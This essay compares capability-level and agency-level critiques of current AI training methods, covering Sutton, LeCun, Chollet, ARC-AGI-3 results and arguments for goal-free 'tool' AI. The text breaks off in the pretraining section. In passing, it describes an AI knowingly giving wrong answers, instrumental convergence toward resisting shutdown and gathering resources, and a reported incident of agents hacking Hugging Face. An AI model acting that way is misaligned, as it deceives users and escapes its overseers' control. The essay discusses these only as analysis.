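# Capability-Level and Agency-Level Critiques of Current AI Methods

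## Two different doubts about today's AI

Most AI systems people now use, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are large language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. Companies first train it to predict human-written text, then train it further with human feedback and rewards for doing tasks well. Some researchers doubt that this method will ever produce a system as capable as a person at all kinds of mental work. Others accept that it may produce extremely capable systems but doubt that those systems will have goals of their own.

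Two separate doubts about current AI methods are often raised together and sometimes treated as one. The *capability-level critique* is that these methods will not reach human-level competence in all domains. The *agency-level critique* is that they yield systems that may be highly competent but do not pursue goals of their own. Both matter for AI safety because much of the worry about advanced AI concerns highly capable systems that pursue goals their makers never intended.

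### Competence and goals come apart

Goal-directedness is the tendency to choose actions because they bring about some outcome, and to change those actions when circumstances change. Both competent and incompetent systems can have a lot of it or very little, and there are familiar machines of all four kinds.

| | Not goal-directed | Goal-directed |
|---|---|---|
| **Not broadly competent** | A thermostat | A chess engine |
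| **Broadly competent** | A chatbot used only to answer questions | A coding agent left to work for a day |

A thermostat turns the heating on below a set temperature and off above it. Some philosophers would credit it with a very simple goal, but it has one fixed response, and if someone leaves a window open it will keep calling for heat all night. A chess engine is much more goal-directed. It compares moves by where they lead, and when the opponent does something unexpected, it finds another route to the same end. But it can only play chess. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade AI systems separately on the complexity of their goals and the range of tasks they can handle. They describe AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, as having the single goal of maximizing its chance of winning, and they give it the lowest grade for range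 that a working system can get.

The chatbot is the reverse case. It can explain a tax rule, translate a letter and suggest a recipe, but it stops after each reply and does nothing more to make sure the recipe turns out well. A coding agent is a language model that is allowed to run commands on a computer. Given a bug report, it reads the code, writes a fix, runs the tests, finds that two of them fail and tries another approach. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) draws roughly the same distinction, counting a system that carries out a whole literature review from one broad question as agentic, but not ChatGPT alone.

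"Broadly competent" in this grid is a weaker condition than human-level competence across the board, so a capability-level critic can accept the grid as it stands. The cells also describe systems in use, not networks. The same network can sit behind the chatbot and the coding agent, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that one model's profile can vary hugely with its tools and surroundings. (Their scale for goals measures something a little different from goal-directedness. ChatGPT-3.5 gets a higher grade on it than AlphaGo, because it can respond sensibly to complicated requests, and few people would conclude that the chatbot is the more goal-directed of the two.)

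Capability and agency can vary independently, so a person can consistently accept both critiques, only one, or neither. Someone may think that language models will stall well short of human ability and still think that they pursue goals, though clumsily, as a weak chess engine does. Someone else may expect language models to outdo every living scientist but to remain something like an extraordinary reference library, with no goals of their own.

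A high score on a hard exam is evidence against the capability-level critique but has almost no bearing on the agency-level critique. The journalist Kelsey Piper separates the two questions in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a 2026 article in The Argument about how capable current models are. Piper describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to modify a video game. When the game crashed, the agent found the screenshot of the error message on Piper's desktop, worked out the cause and fixed the problem while Piper did other work. But Piper also acknowledges that there are reasons to think AI will never develop the kind of will that could become misaligned with humanity.

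### How a language model is trained

Critics object to different stages of training. The first and longest stage is *pretraining*. The network is given a stretch of existing text, mostly from the internet, and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm called gradient descent then slightly adjusts the network's numerical parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Repeating this over an enormous amount of text produces a *base model*.

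A base model continues a user's text instead of replying as a chatbot would. Piper installed one, OpenAI's early GPT-2, and typed "who was the president in 1880". GPT-2 continued the sentence with invented political history in the style of a textbook. When Piper added a request to answer in iambic pentameter, GPT-2 continued that text too. GPT-2 is small and weak by current standards, so its errors don't show how accurate a large base model would be about history, but its tendency to continue text instead of replying comes from its training.

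Companies therefore train the base model further on examples of instructions with good responses. The next step is *learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of responses and mark the better one, and a second network learns to predict their choices. Its predictions serve as scores for the language model's responses. The companies then use these scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes a system more likely to produce outputs that earn high rewards.

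*Reinforcement learning on checkable answers* uses a test instead of human opinion to score a model's responses. A mathematics problem has a known solution, and code either passes its tests or fails, so a program can assign the reward. This training became prominent with models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, treat it as having the same basic structure as learning from human feedback. The model gets one prompt, gives one response and receives one score, which ends the episode (one training attempt at a task, from the first action to the reward). Nothing outside the model changes while it writes, however long the response is.

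That is no longer true in *agentic reinforcement learning*, where the model trains on multi-step tasks, using tools and receiving feedback from an environment. Given a faulty program, it might search the files, edit one, run the tests, read the error and edit again. Each action changes the situation for the next one, and the model has access to only part of that situation at any time. The main reward comes when the task is complete, although Zhang and colleagues note that developers can add smaller rewards for progress along the way.

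An argument about the limits of pretraining is strongest when a model did nearly all its learning in that stage, and it needs extra steps when the model learned a great deal afterwards. In 2016 Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), compared intelligence to a cake. Learning from raw data was the bulk of it, learning from labelled examples was the icing, and reinforcement learning was the cherry. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* matches the stages of a modern language model to this picture almost exactly, but adds that reinforcement learning may take up a larger share of the computing for agents than the comparison suggests.

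### Misalignment, misuse and instrumental convergence

*Misalignment risk* is the risk that an AI system causes serious harm by pursuing aims its developers and users did not intend. *Misuse* is harm that a person deliberately causes with the system's help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), illustrates misuse with a hacker who gets an AI system's help in attacking critical infrastructure. Its example of misalignment is a system that gives confident answers that hold up when people check them, even though the system has information showing that they are wrong.

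Shah and colleagues define misalignment fairly broadly, to include any harm that a system "knowingly" causes against its developer's intent. They read "knowingly" loosely enough to cover an instinctive bias left over from training, even one that involves no aim. They exclude plain mistakes, such as when an agent running a power grid burns out a line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance.

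*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many present techniques for aligning AI plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, even though alignment need not do so in principle. For example, a system that faithfully does whatever its user wants would also help users who want terrible things. Nor does misuse depend on the system having goals. AISafety.info's introductory article *AI may pursue goals* contrasts tools, which fill in the details of what people direct them to do, with agents, which seek out some futures over others and adapt as circumstances change. People can use a tool for good or bad ends, as they can any technology. The agency-level critique concerns the aims of AI systems, so it does not address the aims of the people who use them.

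*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that many different final goals give reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made it widely known with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Suppose that one AI system's goal is to prove a theorem and another's is to raise a shop's profits. Although the goals are unrelated, both systems have a reason to acquire more computing power, which would help them make progress, and to avoid being switched off, which would stop it. If the thesis holds, a system with a harmless-looking goal may still behave harmfully.

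However, the thesis applies only to systems that have goals, and agency-level critics question whether current methods produce such systems. How strongly it applies also depends on the goal. For example, a system that can finish its task in the next minute has little reason to gather resources first.

### What people mean by "current paradigm"

People who argue over these two critiques of current methods often have different methods in mind. In its narrowest use, "current paradigm" means text prediction alone. The best-known criticism of it comes from a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues, which called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning systems that stitch together bits of language according to probability, without any reference to meaning. Gyges points out in *Polly Wants a Better Argument* that the paper defines a language model as a system trained on string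 prediction, which covers only pretraining.

In a broader use, "current paradigm" covers language models together with all their later training. *How reinforcement learning after next-token prediction facilitates learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) credits recent progress in reasoning mainly to this recipe of next-token prediction followed by reinforcement learning. This broader meaning is the best default because it describes how companies make the systems people use.

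The widest use of the term covers any neural network that learns by gradient descent, and sometimes more. Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm by three ideas: more computation and data, learning and search as the ways to exploit them, and better algorithms. They also include tools and the software that turns a model into an agent. This definition covers AlphaGo and would cover most things a deep-learning laboratory is likely to invent next.

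Which meaning we choose can reverse who turns out to be right. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander traces today's models through a series of steps: neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer (the network design behind language models) in 2017, human feedback and chatbots in 2022, and long reasoning before an answer in 2024. People who call for a "new paradigm" want to go back to one of these steps and take another path. Alexander says LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus both think the field went wrong at language models. LeCun thinks deep learning without language models may reach human-level AI, while Marcus expects that deep learning will need to be combined with something else.

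Suppose a laboratory reaches human-level competence with a deep network that isn't a language model. LeCun could fairly claim to have been right about the limits of the current paradigm, but the current paradigm as Shah and colleagues define it would have succeeded.

The scope of the agency-level critique shifts in the same way. The critique is easiest to state about pretraining, in which a network learns from a fixed body of text and takes no actions. Hardly anyone would extend it to every network that learns by gradient descent, because AlphaGo was trained that way and obviously plays to win.

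The common claim that "language models are only predictors" fairly describes both the training and the behaviour of a base model like GPT-2. Piper accepts the claim for base models but rejects it for ChatGPT and Claude, which have learned to give the response that their makers would approve of. One reader commented on the article that language models are next-token predictors at every stage, and that later training merely shifts the predictions.

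The claim that AI only predicts the next word is right about the form of a chatbot's output. A finished chatbot still writes one token at a time, by giving a probability to every candidate. But after reinforcement learning, those probabilities reflect what earned reward rather than estimating what a human author would have written next. As a claim about networks trained by gradient descent in general, it is false. AlphaGo's later versions learned Go entirely by playing against themselves, with no human games to predict, and they choose moves in order to win.

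Saying that a model "only" predicts the next token can also mislead. In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Alexander argues that prediction shaped the network but leaves open what goes on inside it. Researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is purely a prediction task. They found that the network represents the relevant quantities as spiral curves in a six-dimensional space and works with them by rotating the curves. Alexander compares training to evolution, which selected human brains for reproduction, although a person doing arithmetic isn't thinking about children. The argument is a reason not to infer a lack of reasoning from the training objective alone. It doesn't establish that the inner workings amount to reasoning, and a critic can still argue on other evidence that they do not.

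*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 essay, separates seven claims that people make with the "stochastic parrot" label. One, a capability-level critique, is that the apparent skill of language models is a surface pattern that will fail on unfamiliar problems. Another, an agency-level critique, is that a text predictor has no goals of its own. People who hold these two views would change their minds on different evidence and recommend different policies, but they appear to agree because they share a slogan. A critic who has lost the argument on one claim can also switch to another without anyone noticing.

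## The capability-level critique: current methods fall short of human competence

A report on the future of AI research from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) included a much-cited March 2025 survey of 475 researchers. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means human-level competence across the board.

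The question was about scaling current approaches in general (more data, larger networks and more computing power), not language models in particular. A researcher who expected a language model plus one new training method to be enough could still have answered "unlikely". So the result doesn't show that three quarters of researchers thought AGI was far off or language models were useless for reaching it. Most of the sample were academics (67%, according to The Decoder), and the project ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025, when models that reason at length before answering were new.

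The report also lists weaknesses behind these doubts, including long-term planning, generalization beyond the training data, continual learning, causal reasoning and the physical world. The best-known critics make much the same complaints but disagree about which one is fundamental. (They disagree about risk too. LeCun has "zero concerns" about incidents like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, as Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes also expects language models to fall short of superintelligence, but is far more worried about AI.)

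### No learning on the job

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, set out his case in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Following the computer scientist John McCarthy, he defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. On his account, a language model has learned what a person would say in a given situation, and nothing in that training makes one reply better than another except that a person would be more likely to give it. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the right action is whichever one brings more reward.

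Sutton argues that if there is no right thing to say, a model in use can't find out that it said the wrong thing, so it can't learn from experience. He also thinks any competent system has to learn from experience, because the world is vastly more complicated than any mind inside it. He and his former student Khurram Javed call this the *big world hypothesis*. For example, a new employee becomes useful by learning how a particular client likes things done and how the company works, and nobody could have put all of that into the training data beforehand.

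Sutton therefore bases his doubts about the competence of language models on his view that they have no goals. He holds both critiques, and his agency-level critique supports his capability-level one.

Patel objected that language models do have a goal, which is to predict the next token. Sutton replied that this isn't a goal in any substantive sense, because predicting tokens doesn't influence which ones arrive. Patel also pointed out that you can ask a model what a user is likely to say next and get a sensible answer. Sutton agreed, but said that the model won't be "surprised" if the user says something else, meaning that it won't adjust in response to its failed prediction.

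Patel's main objection was that imitation could supply a head start, with learning from experience built on top. Sutton accepts that this is possible in principle, but rejects it for mostly historical reasons. In a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", he observed that AI methods that rely on human knowledge have repeatedly lost to methods that make better use of growing computing power. He suspects that researchers become attached to the knowledge they started with. That is a reasonable bet about how research will go, but it is a much weaker claim than that language models are the wrong starting point.

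The argument from missing goals is also much stronger against pretraining than against later training. A model trained with reinforcement learning on checkable answers gets a reward for being right, so by Sutton's own definition there is a right thing for it to say. When Patel brought up models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad, Sutton conceded that such a model does, in a way, have the goal of finding the proof. But he said mathematics is a special case because its consequences can be computed, while the consequences of acting in the world have to be learned.

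In a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and Javed concentrate on a separate problem that arises after training. Once a company releases a language model, its weights (the network's numerical parameters) stay fixed while people use it. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) make the same complaint in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*. They write that deployed models learn "essentially nothing", and that human experts have to collect new data and rebuild them when conditions change. They add that a bigger training set can't fix this, because real life always contains unseen cases and keeps changing.

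Models do adapt to the conversation so far, and many products save notes about a user. Javed grants that this changes what the model does next, but he doesn't count it as learning. He does count the weight updates that the coding tool Cursor makes to its autocomplete model using data from its users. But as far as he knows, Cursor pools many people's data into one large batch, so no single user can teach their own copy anything specific.

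Companies have a technical reason to train models on a batch of data and then freeze them. Adjusting a whole network to fit one new example damages what it has already learned, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*.

### No model of the physical world

LeCun's technical critique starts from the data rather than goals. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with Google's James Manyika, he explains why predicting the next piece works so well for text. The next word is uncertain, but the list of possible words is finite, so a network can give each one a probability. Video has no comparable list. Even a small colour image, 256 pixels on each side, can take more than 10^473,000 values, and nobody knows how to spread probabilities over them usefully. Most of the fine detail in the next frame also can't be predicted from the previous ones. LeCun says researchers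 have tried cutting images into small squares and treating the squares like words, and that it doesn't work very well.

This objection applies to one kind of pretraining, in which the network has to predict every detail of its input. LeCun still wants to use neural networks and learning by prediction.

A second limitation is the lack of a *world model*. LeCun uses the term for a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an action the system might take. With a world model, a system can compare the predicted results of different actions and choose those that lead to its goal. A pure language model just writes one token after another. LeCun acknowledges that some newer systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose between them, but he considers this a very primitive form of search. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun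 discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that in April 2026 he said almost no AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, which might make them dangerous.

LeCun also thinks that training on expert answers can't cover every question. Companies fine-tune their models on common questions, but there are endless uncommon ones, and a model that seemed brilliant can fail on a slightly different version of a simple question.

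LeCun's favourite evidence is how people learn. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere in all conditions, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Korea Herald report. The comparison is slightly unfair because the teenager has already spent about sixteen years watching things move, but that experience is more or less LeCun's point. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports him arguing that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online.

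World models also need a lot of data, of a kind that is very scarce. *From Tokens to States* (2026) places language models and LeCun's systems on a single spectrum. At the far end, a system has to learn from records of what it observed, what action followed and what it observed next. The paper estimates that about a billion such samples exist, compared with roughly ten trillion tokens of text. If that is right, the gap between language models and world models is partly due to a shortage of these records, and a better design alone won't close it.

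### Weak generalization

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series of tests, makes a different complaint. His organization, ARC Prize, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By this definition, a high exam score may show only that a model already had the skill. Testing whether it can acquire a new one requires a task it could not have practised.

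For several years the results supported Chollet. On the first test, a set of visual puzzles, scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet as saying that everyone's intuitions about AI would need updating.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the earlier versions' puzzles with small video games that come without instructions. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% when it launched. In one comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game its testers knew and had written a *harness* for (the software that connects a model to a task), but 0% on an unfamiliar game. Chollet argued that a truly general system shouldn't need that kind of help, since ordinary people manage without it.

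Sutton gives a theoretical reason to expect results like these. Gradient descent finds weights that solve the training problems. If many solutions would work, nothing in the algorithm favours the one that carries over to new problems. Sutton thinks that when networks generalize well, it's because researchers kept making adjustments until they got that result.

It's hard to see what would count against Sutton's claim about generalization. When Patel pointed to Olympiad problems, Sutton answered that finding the only possible solution isn't generalization. When Patel pointed to coding, where many solutions would work and models have been getting better at choosing good ones, Sutton credited the people who train them. A test on tasks nobody has seen, like Chollet's, is much more informative.

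### What happened when a model met unfamiliar games

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a different one. OpenAI's earlier Sol model had scored 7.8% with the standard harness and Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

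ARC Prize had also asked about 500 members of the public to play the games, and counted how many actions the median successful player needed on each level. With the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than this median player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that models would continue to need much more trial and error than people to solve the games.

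Astra's method matters more for the critique than its score. Astra kept notes in a shorthand it made up as it went along, recording where the objects were, what each control did and which steps to take, in order. In a separate setup where it could also run code, which the human players could not, it wrote small programs for each game. In a maze with guards, for instance, it wrote a program to find routes, added the guards' patrols to it, and used another program to check its predictions against what happened.

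This refutes Sutton's claim that language models don't really predict what will happen and don't adjust when something unexpected occurs. Astra predicted the results of its moves, compared its predictions with what happened in the game, and corrected its picture of the rules. Its play also refutes the claim that models can't cope with an unfamiliar environment unless a person works out the strategy for them. LeCun's remark about agents that can't predict the outcomes of their actions now looks too sweeping, but the result doesn't undermine his main argument, because these games are fully predictable and contain none of the noise he is worried about.

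Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, treats the difference between the two scores as a reason for doubt. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long histories. These are general ways of handling memory, not strategies for particular games, so the 99.9% score doesn't repeat the earlier problem with hand-written help. But the gap is large. At low reasoning effort, Astra scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with the other.

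So performance depended heavily on how much Astra could keep of what it had already worked out. This fits Sutton and Javed's complaint well. Astra learned each game while playing it, but its weights were unchanged when the game ended. Unlike a person, it will play better the next day only if someone has saved the notes.

Pixel Magazine reports that Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had expected and brought forward his forecast for AGI. ARC Prize doesn't describe Astra as AGI, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life.

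Gary Marcus was also impressed. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he calls the result a vindication, because he has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic world models (explicit descriptions of objects and rules, more like algebra than like a network's weights). He says the key question now is how robust the ability is, and he expects plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. Marcus can fairly claim to have been right about the importance of symbols. But as far as outsiders can tell, Astra wrote its own symbols without anyone having to build them in, which weakens the case that deep learning will have to be combined with something else.

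### Proofs, paid work and a simulated body

The popular claim that language models can only recombine what people have already written is now false in mathematics, where AI has been used to find two proofs that nobody had written before. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that month that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. In November, the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers, the most famous open question in mathematics, was settled by a proof found with AI.

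The leading critics had allowed for this. Sutton treated mathematics as a separate case in September 2025, a year before the Navier–Stokes proof, and has since explained why. In a game like Go or a formal proof, the system already knows what each move will do. Sutton thinks the hard part is learning the rules of a world from experience and then planning with them.

LeCun now makes a similar exception for mathematics and software development. In Seoul on October 12, 2026, he said that outside these fields, current AI only replays the knowledge humanity has accumulated, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). According to 凤凰网, he thinks language models do well in these fields because the fields involve predictable sequences, while most information about the real world is much harder to predict.

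These two fields warrant separate treatment because programs can score the answers, which lets developers generate practice problems and rewards almost without limit. But this exception doesn't cover Astra's performance on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Nobody told Astra the rules, so it had to learn them by playing and then plan with them. That is exactly what Sutton said was missing, although the games are far smaller than the world he has in mind.

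Ordinary paid work is a better test of LeCun's claim about everything else. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. A system that only replayed old knowledge probably couldn't do that, since each client wants something slightly different.

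But the best agent still falls short on most of the projects. And in Anthropic's table GPT-6 Astra, which had done almost perfectly on unfamiliar games, reaches only about 21%. That is roughly what Marcus predicted: excellent performance where there is a definite answer, and a lot of trouble elsewhere. The claim that current methods generalize poorly to open-ended work has become much weaker in a year, but it isn't refuted. (Nor does the index say much about learning on the job. A freelance project ends on delivery, long before anyone would expect the worker to know the client well.)

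LeCun's claim at Brown in April that language models are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" is wrong, at least in simulation. In November the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis put general-purpose language models in control of a simulated humanoid robot and gave them ten tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

However, a simulation leaves out much of what LeCun is talking about. Sutton and Javed say that any simulator is tiny compared with the real world and gets details such as friction and motor wear wrong. Engineers typically have to correct a simulator several times before what a robot learns in it works in the real world. A real robot that failed at 39 out of 100 tasks would also be of little use around the house. So LeCun's narrower claim that no current system learns a physical skill as quickly as a teenager learns to drive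 still holds.

The objection to frozen weights also stands, because none of these results bear on it directly, but it's unclear how much it matters. Many of the things a new employee learns are facts, and a model could keep a client's preferences in a page of notes. Skills are harder to capture in notes. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and can no longer walk. Over two or three years, some of them learn to walk again by watching their feet. It's difficult to imagine a language model doing anything comparable by writing notes to itself. If most jobs depend on facts, frozen weights may be a nuisance rather than a barrier. Companies can also retrain their models often.

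### What LeCun and Sutton want to build

LeCun's alternative is a *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. It doesn't try to predict the next image. One network, the encoder $E$, turns each observation $x$ into a short summary. A second network, the predictor $P$, takes the current summary and an action $a$ and predicts the next summary. Training reduces the error

$$\lVert P(E(x_t), a_t) - E(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

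The encoder can leave out whatever can't be predicted. LeCun compares this to physics, where the ideal gas law lets us predict the pressure of a gas without knowing the position of every molecule. But if the encoder produces the same summary for everything, the error is zero and the system has learned nothing. Researchers call this *collapse*, and preventing it is one of the main difficulties.

Once trained, the system can plan by searching for a sequence of actions whose predicted result is close to a given target state. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop world models.

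The results so far are modest. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a version with only 15 million parameters that learns directly from pixels. It handles a range of simple control tasks in two and three dimensions, and plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on much larger networks. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, reports that LeCun and Randall Balestriero published a study in October 2026 in which, they say, a small model forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. These results suggest that the approach is efficient, but neither system comes close to the general ability of Claude or GPT-6. LeCun said in April that the best he could imagine within five years was being convinced that the field is on a good path.

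Dupoux and colleagues want to combine learning from observation with learning from action. Observation would supply the world model, and action would let the system find out what causes what, which is hard to learn by watching. A third component would decide when to use each kind of learning, a decision that human engineers make today.

Sutton's proposed agent has four parts. A *policy* chooses what to do. Perception works out what situation the agent is in. A model of the world predicts what each action would lead to, and a *value function* estimates how well things are going, as a single number $V$. After each step the agent compares its old estimate with what it now knows:

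$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $r$ is the reward the agent just received, $s$ and $s'$ are the situations before and after, and $\gamma$ is a number, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. If $\delta$ is positive, things are going better than expected, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat what it just did. This is how a chess program can learn from capturing a piece long before the game ends. Sutton thinks the same process could let an agent learn during a project whose reward comes only after ten years.

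The agent would keep learning like this for as long as it ran, so Sutton and Javed have to solve catastrophic forgetting. Their new company, Oak Lab, plans to give every weight its own learning speed, so that most of the network barely changes when a new example arrives. It also plans to keep adding units with random weights, to replace the variety that the network loses as it trains. Javed doubts that anyone could add these methods to an existing language model, because the network has to learn how to learn from the start. He also expects the new systems to perform worse than current ones before they perform better, which he thinks is why the large companies won't try.

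Both designs would be more goal-directed than the chatbots they are meant to replace. LeCun's system would choose actions to reach a target state, and Sutton's to get more reward. In Sutton's account, the reward can be anything, such as winning for a chess player or nuts for a squirrel.

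## The agency-level critique: capable systems without goals

LeCun and Sutton want AI systems with goals, but agency-level critics see a lack of goals as an advantage because it would make a highly capable system much safer. Over the years, these critics have given different reasons for expecting capable systems without goals. Some reasons concern what people will choose to build, and others concern how a network learns. The reasons about learning may stop applying as soon as a company adds another stage of training.

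### Tools that report instead of acting

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute, a non-profit trying to work out how to build a "friendly" superintelligent agent. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the part of his critique about *tool AI*. His example is Google Maps, which scores many possible routes and displays the best one. It plans routes far better than its users do, but it has no goal that depends on their following its advice, so it has no reason to trick them.

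Karnofsky describes tools and agents as two short programs that both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity P, given a fixed set of data D. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool explains it to the user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. The tool's program contains no instruction to increase P in the real world, so Karnofsky sees no reason for it to deceive anyone. If more data would improve the answer, the tool can report that and leave the decision to its user. Karnofsky expected general AI to work like a tool by default, since nearly all software already did.

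However, users may be unable to judge the advice. One reader of Karnofsky's critique imagined a program that works out how to bring about peace on earth, reports its plan and waits for someone to press Enter. Two years later there is peace, but no people are left. A driver can usually tell whether a route from Google Maps is sensible, but a plan to reform an economy is much harder to check. *Aligning Agents, Tools, and Simulators*, a 2025 comparison of the risks of different kinds of AI, concludes that tools shift the dangers elsewhere.

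Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Institute, answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, where he renamed tools "non-self-modifying planning Oracles". The name is clumsy, but it makes clear that much of a tool's work is planning. A tool and an agent both search for the action that would maximize P, and differ only in who carries it out.

Karnofsky's argument also relies on programmers being able to separate scoring actions from executing them, as they can in Google Maps. A large language model has no line of code that scores actions, and nobody can be sure what quantity, if any, the network is maximizing. But a company can still keep the model from executing actions by putting it in a chatbot instead of a coding agent. So the distinction between tools and agents still applies to the software around a model, although many of Karnofsky's readers expected people to turn the tools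 into agents anyway.

K. Eric Drexler, an Oxford researcher best known for his work on nanotechnology, extended the idea to a whole economy in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. Drexler expected advanced AI to arrive as a growing collection of *AI services*, such as translating documents or designing chips, each with a bounded task and limited time and resources. Some services would develop new ones, so AI could improve faster and faster. The collection could eventually do anything people can, without any single system having broad goals. People could still build a system with broad goals, but they wouldn't need one to get the benefits of advanced AI.

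One worry about Drexler's picture is that agents with narrow tasks can form a system with a broader goal. When OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, the group was aiming at a proof, however narrow each agent's task may have been. People set that goal, and it had a definite end. The picture would be much less reassuring if the software assigning the tasks had an open-ended aim, such as raising a company's profits indefinitely.

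### Degrees of goal-directedness

Karnofsky drew a sharp line between tools and agents. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes something more like a spectrum. It runs from a thermostat, to a thermostat that also controls the windows, to a system that upgrades the house, buys research and builds a mining empire, all to keep one room at 68 degrees.

The familiar arguments about instrumental convergence apply best to the extreme case, a *utility maximizer*, which always takes whichever action scores highest on a single measure of how good the outcome is. For many such measures, almost any resource in the universe would help raise the score a little. But no physical system can do all the necessary calculations, so every real goal-seeker, including every person, falls short of being a utility maximizer.

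Grace is particularly interested in *weak pseudo-agents*, which make some outcome much more likely but don't search for new ways to achieve it or try to make themselves more consistent. One example is a robot that runs on a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It could reliably tidy a house, but none of its reflexes would lead it to think about improving itself.

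Grace doubts that the market will push AI to the far end of the spectrum. If a maximizer with a slightly wrong goal does terrible damage, its owner will suffer some of it, so a less single-minded system may sell better. Employers, too, often prefer people who predictably follow the rules to people who pursue the company's success in ways nobody foresaw. (Grace accepts that companies would probably still build more agency than is good for society, because other people would bear part of the harm.)

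Some theorists expect AI systems to move along the spectrum by themselves, because a system with inconsistent preferences has a reason to fix them. Grace replies that fixing one inconsistency may not help. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices a problem with oranges and lowers their value to that of pears, its preferences still form a cycle.

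Progress since 2022 has weakened part of Grace's case, because current agents search for new routes to a goal, which a bundle of reflexes would not do. Piper's coding agent did this with the crashed game, and GPT-6 Astra did it in the maze.

But these examples don't address another of Grace's points, that nobody has worked out how much goal-directedness a disaster would require or how strong the forces that produce it are. An AI system whose job is to make Walmart profitable might plan and forecast brilliantly but behave like a person doing that job, without ever trying to take over the world for Walmart's benefit.

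### What pretraining rewards

Karnofsky, Drexler and Grace make arguments about design and demand, which don't depend on any particular training method. The best technical argument for AI without goals applies only to pretraining.

In pretraining, the network predicts each token from the earlier ones, $x_{<t}$. The training loss is

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $p$ is the probability that the network gave it. If the network gave that token a probability of one half, it adds 0.69 to the loss. If the network gave it one in a hundred, it adds 4.6. Gradient descent makes the total smaller.

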